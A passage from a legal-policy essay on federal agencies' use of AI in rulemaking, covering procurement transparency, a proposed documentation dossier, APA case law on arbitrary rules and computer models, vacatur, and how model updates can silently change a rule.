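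Other members of Congress want agencies to use more AI. FedScoop (2026) describes a Republican House bill that resembles Senator Husted's proposal for a yearly AI search of federal regulations, with OMB running the tool. AIP's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026) lists its introduction on January 22, 2026, and no later action. Skerry reports that another bill, H.R. 67, would add AI to agencies' reviews of old rules and let agencies use it to assess mass comments.

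Official advice leaves transparency up to agencies. ACUS has observed that they "might prioritize transparency" to make their AI systems more legitimate and easier to review. Public Citizen, however, wants every agency to disclose when and how it used AI in a rulemaking and which system it used, explain in plain language how that system affected the outcome, and label documents that AI helped to write.

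### What the supplier keeps back

An agency that wants to be open about its AI may not have all the information. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform blame Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the simplified procedure for buying commercial products. The procedure stems from a 1994 law meant to make the government buy things more as a business would, and it is now how federal agencies most often buy AI. Agencies must look for a suitable commercial product and buy it if there is one. The seller doesn't have to give the government more rights than other customers get. An agency can ask for training data, audit logs or the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but the seller can refuse.

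Goodwin and Salem conclude that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12, use it for rulemaking and still comply with the APA. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A commercial model has been trained on huge amounts of text from forums and comment sections, some of it racist or sexist, and might rely on such a factor without the agency knowing.

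An agency can learn more about why a model gave a particular answer by changing one detail, such as the neighbourhood named in an inspection report, and checking whether the answer changes. A complete list of the training data would not explain the answer. The agency can run this test and save its own prompts and outputs without a special contract. But it needs the supplier's cooperation to find out when the model changes and to keep an old version available for retesting, so it should bargain hardest for those terms.

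OMB has twice tried to fix the contracts. The Biden administration issued a memo telling agencies to require transparency documents for some AI purchases. The Trump administration replaced it with one that focused on privacy, government data and American-made AI. Neither memo binds a supplier unless the agency writes the terms into the contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause that would bind contractors directly on matters such as data control and portability, and the technology industry objected that it threatened intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem prefer Part 15, under which agencies negotiate tailored terms. Negotiation is slower, and the delay is justified for a system that shapes regulations but not for one that only fixes cross-references.

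Congress could fill part of the gap by regulating developers. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on March 26, 2026, would require developers of certain large models to publish how they train, evaluate and monitor them, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that the bill would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Agencies could then cite this information without negotiating for it, but they would still have to document their own use of AI.

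### A dossier for one rule

Caputo proposes a standard form for that documentation, the Model and System Dossier. An agency would prepare one whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on in rulemaking or adjudication, and would add it to the administrative record. The Dossier has nine parts, which would be more detailed when the stakes are higher.

A good test is a real rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which since 2013 has barred lenders from tying loan officers' pay to a mortgage's interest rate or other terms. The bureau has said that it may rescind this provision. Silver, who helped write the rule, recalls in *AI for Federal Rulemaking* that seven lawyers and economists worked on it nearly full-time for over a year. Silver also notes that if the provision is rescinded, a much stricter statute automatically applies, so a repeal meant to relieve lenders could burden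 them more.

Suppose the bureau uses a tool like SweetREX to assess the provision, draft the repeal and sort the comments. The Dossier might contain the following:

1. Identity, scope and role. The bureau names the model and the three tasks, and states which decisions people made. Caputo also asks whether reviewers use their discretion in practice, so the bureau reports how often they rejected the tool's recommendations.
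2. Data. The bureau describes what it knows about the training data, admits the gaps, and lists the documents it gave the model. If the list omits the stricter statute, a commenter can see why the tool missed the trap.
3. Performance. Before using the tool, the bureau runs it on perhaps 200 provisions that lawyers have already classified. It reports separately how often the tool called a required provision optional and how often it did the reverse. It also breaks the results down by type of provision, since a tool that handles paperwork rules well may fail on pay rules.
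4. Stress tests. Staff try provisions whose repeal would bring a stricter statute into force, prompts that hint at the desired answer, and comments with hidden instructions. If the tool fails and the bureau uses it anyway, the bureau explains why.
5. Monitoring. Staff recheck a sample of outputs at each stage and stop using the tool if errors pass a limit set in advance. This part can be short for a single repeal, but a system that decides benefit claims for years would need much more.
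6. Traceability. The bureau keeps the prompts, the outputs and the passages that the tool cited for each recommendation. It warns that the model's explanation of its own answer may not be what actually produced the answer.
7. Change log. Each change to the model or the prompt gets a date and a reason. A reader could then see, for instance, that the supplier replaced the model after the proposal, so that the bureau sorted comments with a version it had never tested.
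8. Governance. The bureau identifies who owns the system, who can authorise changes, who reviews its performance and whom staff should tell about a problem.
9. Procurement. The bureau sets out its rights to audit the system, get data and move to another supplier. It lists anything the supplier withheld as a trade secret and explains what the bureau could not check as a result.

The first, sixth and seventh parts would probably help challengers most, and they take little work because software can save most of the material automatically. Testing takes more work, but the bureau could reuse the results for other repeals as long as the model and the task stayed similar. If a supplier claims that material is secret, Caputo suggests that courts let challengers' experts see it under a protective order, which limits who else can read it.

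Caputo would have courts defer to properly audited systems, which would give agencies an incentive to prepare a good Dossier, though challengers could still attack its omissions. But the proposal is not law, and it only covers systems that an agency adopts and intends to rely on. It might not cover a bureau lawyer who uses a commercial chatbot to turn notes into a preamble. The bureau could say that it did not "rely" on the result, much as agencies deny that an output is the "principal basis" for a decision. A short signed statement in every preamble, saying whether AI produced evidence, sorted comments or drafted the reasons, would cover such cases. An official who now says nothing about using AI would have to tell the truth or sign a false statement.

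## Defending an AI-assisted rule in court

No court appears to have ruled on whether a regulation written with AI's help is valid, and the former officials' warnings that SEJ summarised mention no such ruling. The closest case, on humanities grants, concerned the cancellation of individual grants, and the judge did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary. Lawyers challenging or defending an AI-assisted rule therefore have to argue from older cases, mostly about agencies that explained their decisions badly or relied on computer models they could not justify.

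### Four ways to be arbitrary

The usual starting point is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal highway safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that people could detach, and in 1981 the agency repealed the whole requirement because it doubted that enough people would leave the belts attached. The Supreme Court pointed out that this doubt applied only to detachable belts, and that the agency still considered airbags effective. The agency had devoted "not one sentence" of its explanation to requiring airbags alone. All nine justices found that omission arbitrary, though four thought the agency had said enough about the belts.

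The Court did not require agencies to examine every conceivable alternative, and it accepted that an agency may repeal a safety rule because its benefits are seriously uncertain. But the agency has to explain how the evidence leads to the repeal. Reciting "substantial uncertainty", the sort of phrase a language model easily produces, is not enough.

The opinion names four faults that make a rule arbitrary. Ascher and Lewis noticed how closely they resemble the known weaknesses of LLMs. In the rule on truck brakes, they might look like this:

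| Fault | How AI could cause it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a factor that Congress did not intend | The prompt brings in a goal from outside the statute | The prompt favours American brake makers, but the statute mentions only safety and cost |
| Entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem | A summary drops an option or an objection | Nobody assesses whether the air lines freeze |
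| Giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | The model misreads a long record | The preamble reports 20% fewer crashes in a trial that found 10% |
| Reaching a conclusion too implausible to be expertise | The model writes a fluent sentence that makes no sense | The brakes will prevent 4,000 of the 3,000 crashes that faulty brakes cause |

An opponent can find the last two flaws by comparing the preamble with the record, and the agency can do the same first. Anyone whose objection is missing can also easily spot the omission. An improper factor in a prompt is the hardest to detect, because the preamble can give proper reasons for the option the prompt favoured.

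### Whose reasons they are

An agency that finds a fault in a rule after publishing it cannot repair the rule by making a better argument in court. This principle comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on principles of fairness that it thought earlier court decisions had settled, but the justices concluded that those decisions did not go that far. The commission might have been able to justify the order another way, but the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the commission had used.

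Courts are less strict with Congress and with each other than they are with agencies. They regularly uphold statutes for reasons Congress never gave, and an appeals court can affirm a judgment that rests on the wrong reason. Kevin Stack's article *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that distrust of agency lawyers does not fully explain the stricter treatment of agencies.

Under *Chenery*, if an official with the necessary authority signs a preamble that a model wrote, its reasons are the agency's, and the agency must defend the rule on those reasons. Suppose the model supports the claim that the new brakes prevent 10% of crashes with a study that does not exist. The agency's lawyers cannot substitute a real study they find later, even if it has the same result. The rule might still survive, because section 706 of the APA requires judges to take account of whether an error was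 prejudicial, and one false citation among ten good ones probably isn't. If the invented study was the only support for the 10% figure, the court should set the rule aside.

The *Chenery* principle excludes arguments that lawyers write for the lawsuit, but it gives much less protection against reasons produced after the decision and before publication. A model can write equally convenient arguments an hour before the official signs, when everyone has already settled on the answer, and a court applying *Chenery* will treat them as the agency's own. Agency staff could always write such arguments too, but a model writes them faster.

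### What the computer-model cases require

Judges have dealt with agencies' computer models since the 1970s, and these cases are the best precedent for an LLM that supplies evidence. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that responsibility must remain with "the agency rather than the computer" (quoted in Ascher and Lewis).

EPA was limiting sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted every plant to remove at least 90% of it, but EPA let plants that burned low-sulphur coal remove as little as 70%. An economic model had forecast that national emissions in 1995 would be about the same either way, because stricter controls would make new plants expensive to run and power companies would keep their dirty old ones going for longer.

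The judges were uneasy about relying on such models, which they called "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation", and wrote that a slight change in one assumption can transform the results. EPA won because it had published its assumptions, invited comments on them and rerun the model with its critics' figures. With higher oil prices and less nuclear power in the model, the stricter standard did cut emissions by another 100,000 tons, but at a cost of $1.8 billion, or $18,000 a ton, compared with an average of about $1,200 a ton for the standard EPA chose.

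An agency should expose the model's data and assumptions to the public, consider comments on them, admit uncertainties, and keep responsibility for the policy decision. The court called these precautions "safety valves", but it didn't explain what an agency must do to keep that responsibility. EPA's officials had seen several sets of results and chosen among several standards, so the case leaves open whether an official who considers only one machine-made recommendation has kept enough responsibility.

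If someone challenges a model, the agency must provide a "full analytical defense" of it, in the words of a later decision. It must also be "conscious of the limits of the model". *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) surveyed 30 years of challenges to EPA's models. Challengers who argued only that EPA could have built a more accurate model usually lost. They did much better when they showed that a model failed in a particular setting and EPA replied vaguely. EPA lost one case in which it had used a general air-dispersion model for a chemical that is solid at 20°C and therefore would not escape as a gas.

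It also lost part of *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, in which the D.C. Circuit (2001) reviewed limits on nitrogen oxides from power plants. EPA needed to know how much fuel each state's plants would burn in 2007. It took the yearly growth rate g that its model predicted for 2001 to 2010 and applied it to an earlier starting point, roughly as

use in 2007 = use in 1996 × (1 + g)¹¹.

The court did not object to the model itself, but it faulted EPA for not explaining why it used a growth rate from the wrong decade. Plants in Michigan and West Virginia had already burned more fuel in 1998 than EPA projected for 2007. EPA also had model results for 1996 to 2001, which it used to estimate costs. The judges allowed that the choice of growth rate might be reasonable, but EPA needed to have justified it in the rulemaking.

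Ascher and Lewis would apply the same duties to LLMs, though some are harder to meet than others. EPA could list its assumptions about oil prices, but an LLM has no such list. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current systems reach their conclusions. An agency can still test an LLM much as EPA tested its model, by rewording the prompt, trying a second model and comparing a sample of the answers with those of human experts. If the count of faulty brakes varies widely with the wording of the prompt, the agency ought to publish that as one of the model's limits.

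As with disclosure, these precedents apply better to evidence produced with AI than to text drafted with it, because a judge can assess a written argument without knowing how it was written.

### Three views of one rule

Suppose the transport agency completes its brake rule as follows. A model processes a year's 100,000 crash reports and attributes 3,000 of the crashes to faulty brakes. The agency's engineers run a road trial, which shows that new brakes would prevent 10% of such crashes. At $2 million a crash, the benefit is $600 million a year, and the cost is $400 million. The model drafts a clear preamble that answers every significant comment. The responsible official spends 12 minutes on it and signs. An outside auditor has found that the model classifies 98% of crash reports correctly.

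The rule has a flaw that nobody has noticed. The model's only error is that it classifies 2% of the crashes with other causes as brake crashes. If T is the true number of brake crashes, then T + 0.02 × (100,000 − T) = 3,000, so T is only about 1,020. The new brakes would prevent 102 crashes, worth $204 million, which is about half of what the brakes cost.

Jones and Ünel, of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school, would expect this rule to survive. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, they argue that a court is unlikely to examine how an agency used AI if the agency supports the published rule with evidence, answers the major comments and explains its reasoning coherently. They add that learning about the use of AI might persuade a judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons to reject the rule.

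This position is the most convincing of the three as a prediction of how courts will rule, since they rarely look beyond an agency's published explanation. Its weakness is that the explanation contains only what the agency included. The false alarms would appear in the test data, which a court following this approach would have no reason to examine.

Jones and Ünel also advise that an agency is safer if the model sets out three possible standards with their advantages and disadvantages, and officials choose one, than if the agency adopts a single proposal without further explanation. That helps only if the alternatives are serious, because a model asked for three options can easily produce one good one and two that nobody would pick. Jones and Ünel also see less risk in a product trained on the agency's own data than in a public chatbot. An agency can inspect its own data more easily, but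 the product can still misread a crash report, so measured error rates matter more than where the training data came from.

Ascher and Lewis would object to the brake rule on two grounds. The first is that the agency did not properly justify its use of the model. This objection follows fairly directly from the computer-model cases, since a 98% figure alone is not a full analytical defence. If the agency had to defend the model in detail, it would probably have to report false alarms and missed cases separately, and any competent economist could then do the calculation above.

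Ascher and Lewis also object that 12 minutes of review is not deliberation. They cite the APA's duty to consider comments and the Supreme Court's demand that an agency "examine the relevant data". From these they infer that Congress wanted agencies to actually reason through a problem, which an official who approves a model's choice has not done. The text gives them real support. But an agency can deliberate through its staff, the engineers here ran a careful trial, and no court has set a minimum reading time. The objection would be much stronger if the model had also chosen the remedy and nobody had considered more frequent inspections as an alternative.

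More deliberation might not have saved this rule either, because an official could consider the $600 million figure for a week without doubting the crash count. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They developed it for rules that a model both chooses and justifies with hardly any human review, and they leave more limited uses of AI for later work.

Caputo worries that asking agencies to explain AI outputs will reward those that tell the most convincing stories. Caputo proposes that courts instead ask whether the agency tested, documented and monitored its system, and whether an independent auditor confirmed this. If so, courts would presume that the technical parts of the rule were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

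The brake rule would probably get that presumption. Whether a haulier could overcome it depends on what the audit covered. If the agency's Dossier broke the errors down by type, the flaw would be easy to prove. If it reported only the 98% figure, the court would defer to a count that was almost three times too high. An audit also can't settle how much hauliers should pay to prevent a crash, which is a policy decision that the agency has to defend in the ordinary way.

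Caputo proposes dividing the auditing among units inside agencies, inspectors general, and outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Several of them would need more technical staff. Judges also have no agreed audit standard to apply yet, so they would be wise to wait for Congress or an expert body to write one before deferring.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Jones and Ünel predict what courts will do, Ascher and Lewis argue about what the APA already demands, and Caputo proposes something new. An agency's lawyer could accept the prediction and still advise the agency to do the testing, because one informed comment would change the case. If a haulier had reported the false alarms in a comment and the agency had dismissed it, the rule would be vulnerable on any of these views.

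### Pretext and closed minds

A rule can also fail in court because the agency's stated reason was not its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that the evidence could support adding the question, but five justices concluded that the stated reason was contrived because Commerce officials had gone looking for a department willing to request it. The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

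To prove pretext, a challenger has to show that the published reason for a decision is not the real one. For example, it is pretext if an official repeals the brake rule as a favour to a manufacturer and has a model supply safety reasons. Asking a model to write the best case for a decision is not pretext in itself. Government lawyers routinely write such cases, and officials may come to a rulemaking with strong preferences.

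The legal defect is less clear when an official follows the model's recommendation without having any reason of their own. Ascher and Lewis think the agency risks a finding that its reasons were contrived. But the census case involved a hidden motive, and there may be none here. A challenger would probably do better to argue that the agency failed to consider the matter.

Under the closed-mind test, a court can disqualify the deciding official on a "clear and convincing showing" of an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has met this standard, and the Supreme Court has declined to read a general requirement of open-mindedness into the APA. Ascher and Lewis suggest that AI might change the analysis, because even an opinionated official is free to change their mind, while a model instructed to rebut every comment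 may be unable to concede anything.

This probably overstates the model's importance. The official can change the instructions, and today's models readily concede a point if the prompt allows it. The instructions are better evidence of what their writer intended. If a challenger could obtain it, a prompt such as "Rebut every comment and recommend no changes" would be unusually clear proof that the agency never meant to consider the comments.

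Challengers could make an easier argument from an older case, *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas*, because they would not have to disqualify anyone. A steel company asked EPA to take its waste off the list of hazardous wastes. EPA refused, using a model of groundwater contamination on which it had never properly invited comments. It eventually answered the company's criticisms, but according to McGarity and Wagner, the court thought the answers showed a closed mind and did not make up for the missing notice. EPA had treated the model's basic propositions as settled. An agency that runs the same 8,000-word prompt on hundreds of regulations and won't reconsider the prompt's criteria would be open to the same objection.

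### Stricter on law, more lenient on facts

The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) made it harder to defend the statutory interpretation behind an AI-assisted rule. Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, so a repeal based on a doubtful but defensible reading might have survived, even if an AI tool had produced that reading. Courts no longer defer in this way, so an agency that uses a tool like SweetREX to judge what statutes require is using AI for the part of the work where it gets the least leeway. Judges may still give some weight to an agency's reading if it reflects experience and careful thought, but that is harder to show when the reading came from a commercial model.

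*Appalachian Power* involved both kinds of review. The court deferred to EPA's interpretation of the Clean Air Act and separately examined whether the agency had rationally explained the growth rates. *Loper Bright* ended that deference but did not change how courts review an agency's explanation.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made courts defer more to agencies on technical work. A lower court had faulted the environmental study for a proposed 88-mile railway, which would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, because the study neglected the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies. Caputo sees the ruling as consistent with *Loper Bright*, since in both cases the Court was trying to make government simpler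 to follow.

The railway case interpreted a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate what they decide, so it may not extend to everything an agency does in a rulemaking. But government lawyers will surely cite it when a challenger argues that an agency should have tested its LLM more thoroughly. A challenger who can find a legal error should lead with that. Specific objections that the agency failed to answer also remain good grounds for a challenge, as the ozone case showed in 2024.

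### What happens if the agency loses

When a court finds a rule arbitrary, it normally sets the rule aside for everyone, which lawyers call vacatur. It can also send the rule back to the agency for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime. Judges choose by weighing how serious the error is against how much disruption vacatur would cause. For example, if most hauliers have already bought the brakes the rule requires, removing the rule at once would achieve less.

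Caputo argues that vacatur can do more harm than good when an AI system has decided huge numbers of cases. Cancelling every decision could leave millions of people waiting for a new one, including many whom the error never affected. A court could instead order the agency to fix a specific fault or bring in outside auditors. But Caputo accepts that vacatur may be necessary if the AI systematically denied benefits to eligible people.

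An agency that loses can often reach the same result again with better reasons. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so after *Chenery*, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947 in an opinion by Justice Murphy. EPA also explained its growth rates again, and Judge Sentelle held in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (a 2004 decision, not the later one about coal) that the explanation was now adequate.

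Language models make such second attempts much faster. Redoing a rule that a court sent back used to take an agency months, which gave it a reason to be careful the first time. If a model can write a new preamble in an afternoon, the court might reasonably ask what else the agency did before trying again. For the brake rule, a persuasive answer would be that staff had reread the 3,000 crash reports the model flagged.

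The Trump administration wants to limit vacatur, in which a court sets aside a rule for everyone. On October 14, 2026, it asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA allows this and, if so, when. According to Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association* (2026), the case began when medical providers in Texas challenged a rule on surprise medical bills. An appeals court then struck down parts of the rule nationwide. The site's forecasting model put the chance that the justices would take the case at 76%. The request was still pending in mid-November.

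The Justice Department argues that a court should block a rule only for the people or groups that sued, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling restricted nationwide injunctions in a similar way but did not apply to vacatur. Aditya Bamzai, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told Reuters that agencies could keep enforcing a rule against everyone else, potentially for years.

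If the government wins, the brake rule would no longer apply to the hauliers who sued, but the rest would still have to buy brakes that cost twice what they are worth. A trade association could sue on behalf of its members, but a small firm outside the association would need its own case. Limiting relief to those who sued would also favour an agency that drafts rules quickly with AI, because its opponents would need more lawsuits to stop each rule.

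Relief for the plaintiffs alone makes little sense if the agency has unlawfully repealed a safety rule. If a group of crash victims proves that the repeal of a brake standard was arbitrary, a court can't restore safe trucks only for them, because they share the road with everyone else. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that sometimes "the only sensible solution is to wipe it off the books". Under the 2025 ruling, an order may benefit other people if the plaintiffs can't get complete relief otherwise, so the victims might still get the standard back for everyone.

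## Rules whose content a model changes after adoption

Commenters and courts examine a rule as the agency wrote it. If a model supplies part of the rule's content, a later update to the model can change what the rule requires after the comment period and any lawsuits are over, even though the published text stays the same. Whether the agency then needs a new rulemaking depends mostly on what it wrote in the original rule.

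### Four kinds of moving rule

A published formula that takes in new data raises the fewest problems. For example, a 2015 statute requires agencies to raise their maximum civil penalties each January in line with consumer prices. If the maximum is $10,000 and prices have risen 3%, the new maximum is $10,300. Congress let agencies skip notice and comment for these adjustments, and commenters would have little to add, since anyone with the price index can calculate the new maximum. Even without that exemption, an agency using new data would only be applying the formula, while switching to a different price index would amend it.

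Some rules adopt an outside standard along with its later revisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed American companies to follow generally accepted accounting principles, which a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, keeps revising. A company's duties can therefore change without a vote at the commission. Most federal rules don't change this way, because an agency may incorporate only a particular edition of an outside publication. For example, the quality rule for medical device makers, in force since February 2026, adopts the 2016 edition of an international standard, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. By the same logic, a rule could adopt version 3 of a supplier's model, but not whichever version the supplier currently offers.

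A fixed model can also compute a threshold. In areas with polluted air, planners must show that traffic on planned roads will stay within an emissions budget. State officials calculate the budget with a computer model of vehicle emissions, and planners use the latest version of the model to show compliance. When EPA releases a new version, a road plan that used to fit the budget may no longer fit, even though the budget is the same. EPA announces each new version in the Federal Register and gives planners between three months and two years to start using it.

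Makers of AI medical devices generally lock their models once a regulator has authorised them, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices. A locked model can still make errors when circumstances change. In Caputo's example, a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may misjudge claims involving long COVID. It is hard to call this an amendment to the rule, because the agency has not done anything. A claimant who was refused would have to appeal or petition for a new rule.

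Retraining is the hardest case. Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members, and uses a statistical model to predict each member's costs from diagnoses. Officials sometimes re-estimate the model on newer data, and a diagnosis that used to raise the payment may then add nothing. Congress requires them to announce such changes in advance and take comments before setting the year's rates. A benefits agency that retrains a neural network does much the same thing, but usually no statute requires it to announce the result.

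An agency that rents a large language model may not know whether the model is fixed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that many changes happen outside the model's weights, such as changes to the standing instructions, the safety filters, the documents the system retrieves or the amount of computing allowed per answer. A supplier could change any of these and keep the same product name.

### When an update amends the rule

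The APA defines rulemaking as "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", and an agency has to amend a rule by the same procedure it used to issue it. Suppose the transport agency's brake rule, which went through notice and comment, covers trucks that a model rates as high-risk. The agency could have written it in at least three ways:

- The text names version 3 of the model and a cut-off score of 70. Moving to version 4 changes the text, so the agency has to propose the change and take comments.
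- The text covers trucks rated high-risk "by the agency's current model". The text never changes, but a haulier can object that the agency never gave proper notice of what the rule requires, since nobody could comment on version 4 before it existed.
- The text covers trucks with "unsafe brakes", and inspectors use the model to identify them. The agency can say that an update only changes how it interprets its own rule.

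The agency's best authority for that last argument is the US Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). Federal law exempts some administrative employees from overtime pay. Labor Department officials wrote in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not qualify for the exemption, in 2006 that they did, and in 2010 that they did not. The department issued each interpretation without asking for comments. Since 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had required notice and comment when an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because the APA lets agencies issue interpretive rules without notice and comment, and therefore lets agencies change them the same way. Interpretive rules explain how an agency reads the law but do not have the force of law.

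The mortgage lenders argued that a big enough change in how a regulation is interpreted in effect amends it. Justice Sotomayor answered that amending and interpreting are different acts, citing a dictionary that defines "amend" as changing the wording. Her answer is a problem for Caputo, whose trigger rests on nearly the same argument as the lenders'. Caputo replies that the trigger depends on substance, and that an agency whose update materially alters the standard it applies has amended its rule "in fact".

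Caputo's argument is more convincing for a system that decides cases than it was for the Labor Department's letters. A court could disregard the 2010 letter and read the regulation for itself, but an automatic refusal affects the claimant immediately. The Supreme Court also left open whether the 2010 letter was really a binding rule, because the lenders had waived that argument. In *General Electric v. EPA* (2002), the D.C. Circuit struck down a guidance document on assessing the risks of certain industrial chemicals because it bound both applicants and the agency in practice. A challenger should therefore argue that the model itself works as a binding rule and needed notice and comment from the start. Evidence that staff never depart from the model's output would support that argument.

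Courts cannot create a lighter procedure for updates. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), an environmental group complained that the Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule without letting opponents demand documents or cross-examine witnesses. An appeals court found the procedure inadequate, but the US Supreme Court reversed, holding that the APA sets the maximum procedure that courts may generally impose on rulemaking. Agencies may still offer more, and Congress may require more.

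That limit exposes a tension in Caputo's proposal. After a material change, Caputo would require the agency to update its Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect, which is less than notice and comment requires. But Caputo also writes that the APA's existing amendment process should apply. If the update amends a rule that went through notice and comment, the APA ordinarily requires notice and comment again. If it does not amend a rule, *Vermont Yankee* prevents a court from requiring the lighter notice. The requirement to give the lighter notice after a material change would therefore have to come from Congress or from the agency's own regulations, which bind the agency.

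Arbitrary-and-capricious review still applies to an unannounced update. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency that changes its position must show that it is aware of the change and give good reasons for it. An agency that installed a new model version without measuring its effect could not meet either requirement.

Caputo also compares the trigger to the "logical outgrowth" test, under which a final rule may differ from the proposal only if people could have anticipated the change. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), the Agriculture Department had proposed limits on sugary cereals in a food programme for mothers and young children. The proposal allowed flavoured milk, as the programme had before, but the final rule removed it. A federal appeals court ordered a new comment period, because the proposal had given chocolate makers no reason to defend flavoured milk.

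An agency that proposes a rule using version 3 of a model and adopts it using version 4 could fail this test if the two versions treat many people differently. The test compares a proposed rule with the final one, so it does not directly govern an update two years later. But it suggests a sensible standard for such updates, which is whether the people affected could have predicted the change from what the agency had published.

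### What makes a change material

Caputo offers four factors for judging whether an update is material:

| Factor | Example of a material change | How the agency could check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The refusal rate moves by more than a limit set in advance | Run both versions on the same past claims |
| Reasoning | The model relies on medical evidence where it used to rely on work history | Change one fact in a file and see whether the answer changes |
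| Affected groups | Accuracy improves overall but gets worse for one group | Break the results down by group |
| Architecture | The agency replaces the model with a different kind | Ask the supplier |

A change in the model's reasoning matters even if the totals stay the same, because claimants need to know what evidence to send. Caputo suggests checking whether the neural network's internal activity on a fixed set of test cases has changed. That requires access to the model's internals, which many suppliers refuse to give, and the activity could change a lot while the decisions stay the same. Altering facts in test files is more practical.

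Architecture seems the least useful factor, because a new kind of model might decide almost every claim as the old one did, while one extra sentence in the prompt could change thousands of decisions. *Silent Updates* would require disclosure of any change to prompts, filters and other components. That would cover the extra sentence but also a corrected typo, so the rule makes more sense for the Dossier's change log than for public notices.

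### A two-point trigger at work

Suppose a model decides 100,000 disability claims a year, and an update raises its refusal rate from 30% to 33%. One group files 10,000 of the claims.

| | Claims | Refused before | Refused after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 4,200 (42%) | 1,200 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 27,000 (30%) | 28,800 (32%) | 1,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 30,000 (30%) | 33,000 (33%) | 3,000 |

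The group makes 10% of the claims but receives 40% of the extra refusals. If the agency had promised to treat a change of more than two percentage points in the refusal rate as material, overall or for any group, this update would exceed the limit by one point overall and by ten points for the group.

Under Caputo's lighter procedure, the agency would have to announce the update and explain why it expects 3,000 more refusals, 1,200 of them in one group. It could still go ahead, perhaps because the old version was approving people whom the statute excludes, but it would have to give that reason, and the group's lawyers could ask for the evidence. If the update amounts to amending a binding rule, the agency would also have to take and answer comments before using the new version.

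The agency should set the limit before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose one that the update already meets. It also needs to measure each group separately. If one group's refusal rate rose to 42% while everyone else's fell to 28.7%, the overall rate would stay at 30%, and a trigger based on the overall rate would not be set off.

Small updates can also add up. Three in a row that each raised refusals by 1.5 points would produce 4,500 more refusals a year, even though none of them exceeded the limit. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one it announced, not just with the one being replaced.

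The net change also doesn't show how many people get a different answer. A rise of 3,000 refusals could mean that the new version refuses 5,000 people the old one would have approved and approves 2,000 it would have refused. *Silent Updates* proposes a separate trigger for this kind of drift, based on how much a system's answers change across a large set of test prompts.

When an agency tests both versions on the same claims, it can't mistake a change in who applies for an effect of the model. The sample has to be fairly large. With the 7,000 changed answers above, a random sample of 1,000 claims would estimate the three-point rise with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the true rise might be below two points. A sample of 10,000 would cut the margin to about half a point. Running a model on 10,000 old claims is inexpensive, so an agency has little reason to use a much smaller sample.

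The two-point limit is a policy choice, since it lets the agency refuse up to 2,000 more people a year without telling anyone. The public should be able to comment on the limit when the agency first adopts the system.

### The French ruling on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data-protection law that let public bodies base more individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. A group of senators objected that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules. They argued that officials would not know which rules the algorithm had applied, and that the government would have handed its regulatory power to software. They added that rules cannot be published if nobody can determine them in advance.

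The court that reviews French statutes before they take effect struck down a few words elsewhere in the law but upheld the provision on algorithmic decisions, in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018). It reasoned that the provision only lets officials apply rules and criteria that they have defined in advance. It also relied on three conditions:

- The decision must say that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If officials cannot disclose how it works without revealing a protected secret, they may not rely on it alone.
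- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. A judge can also demand its characteristics.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

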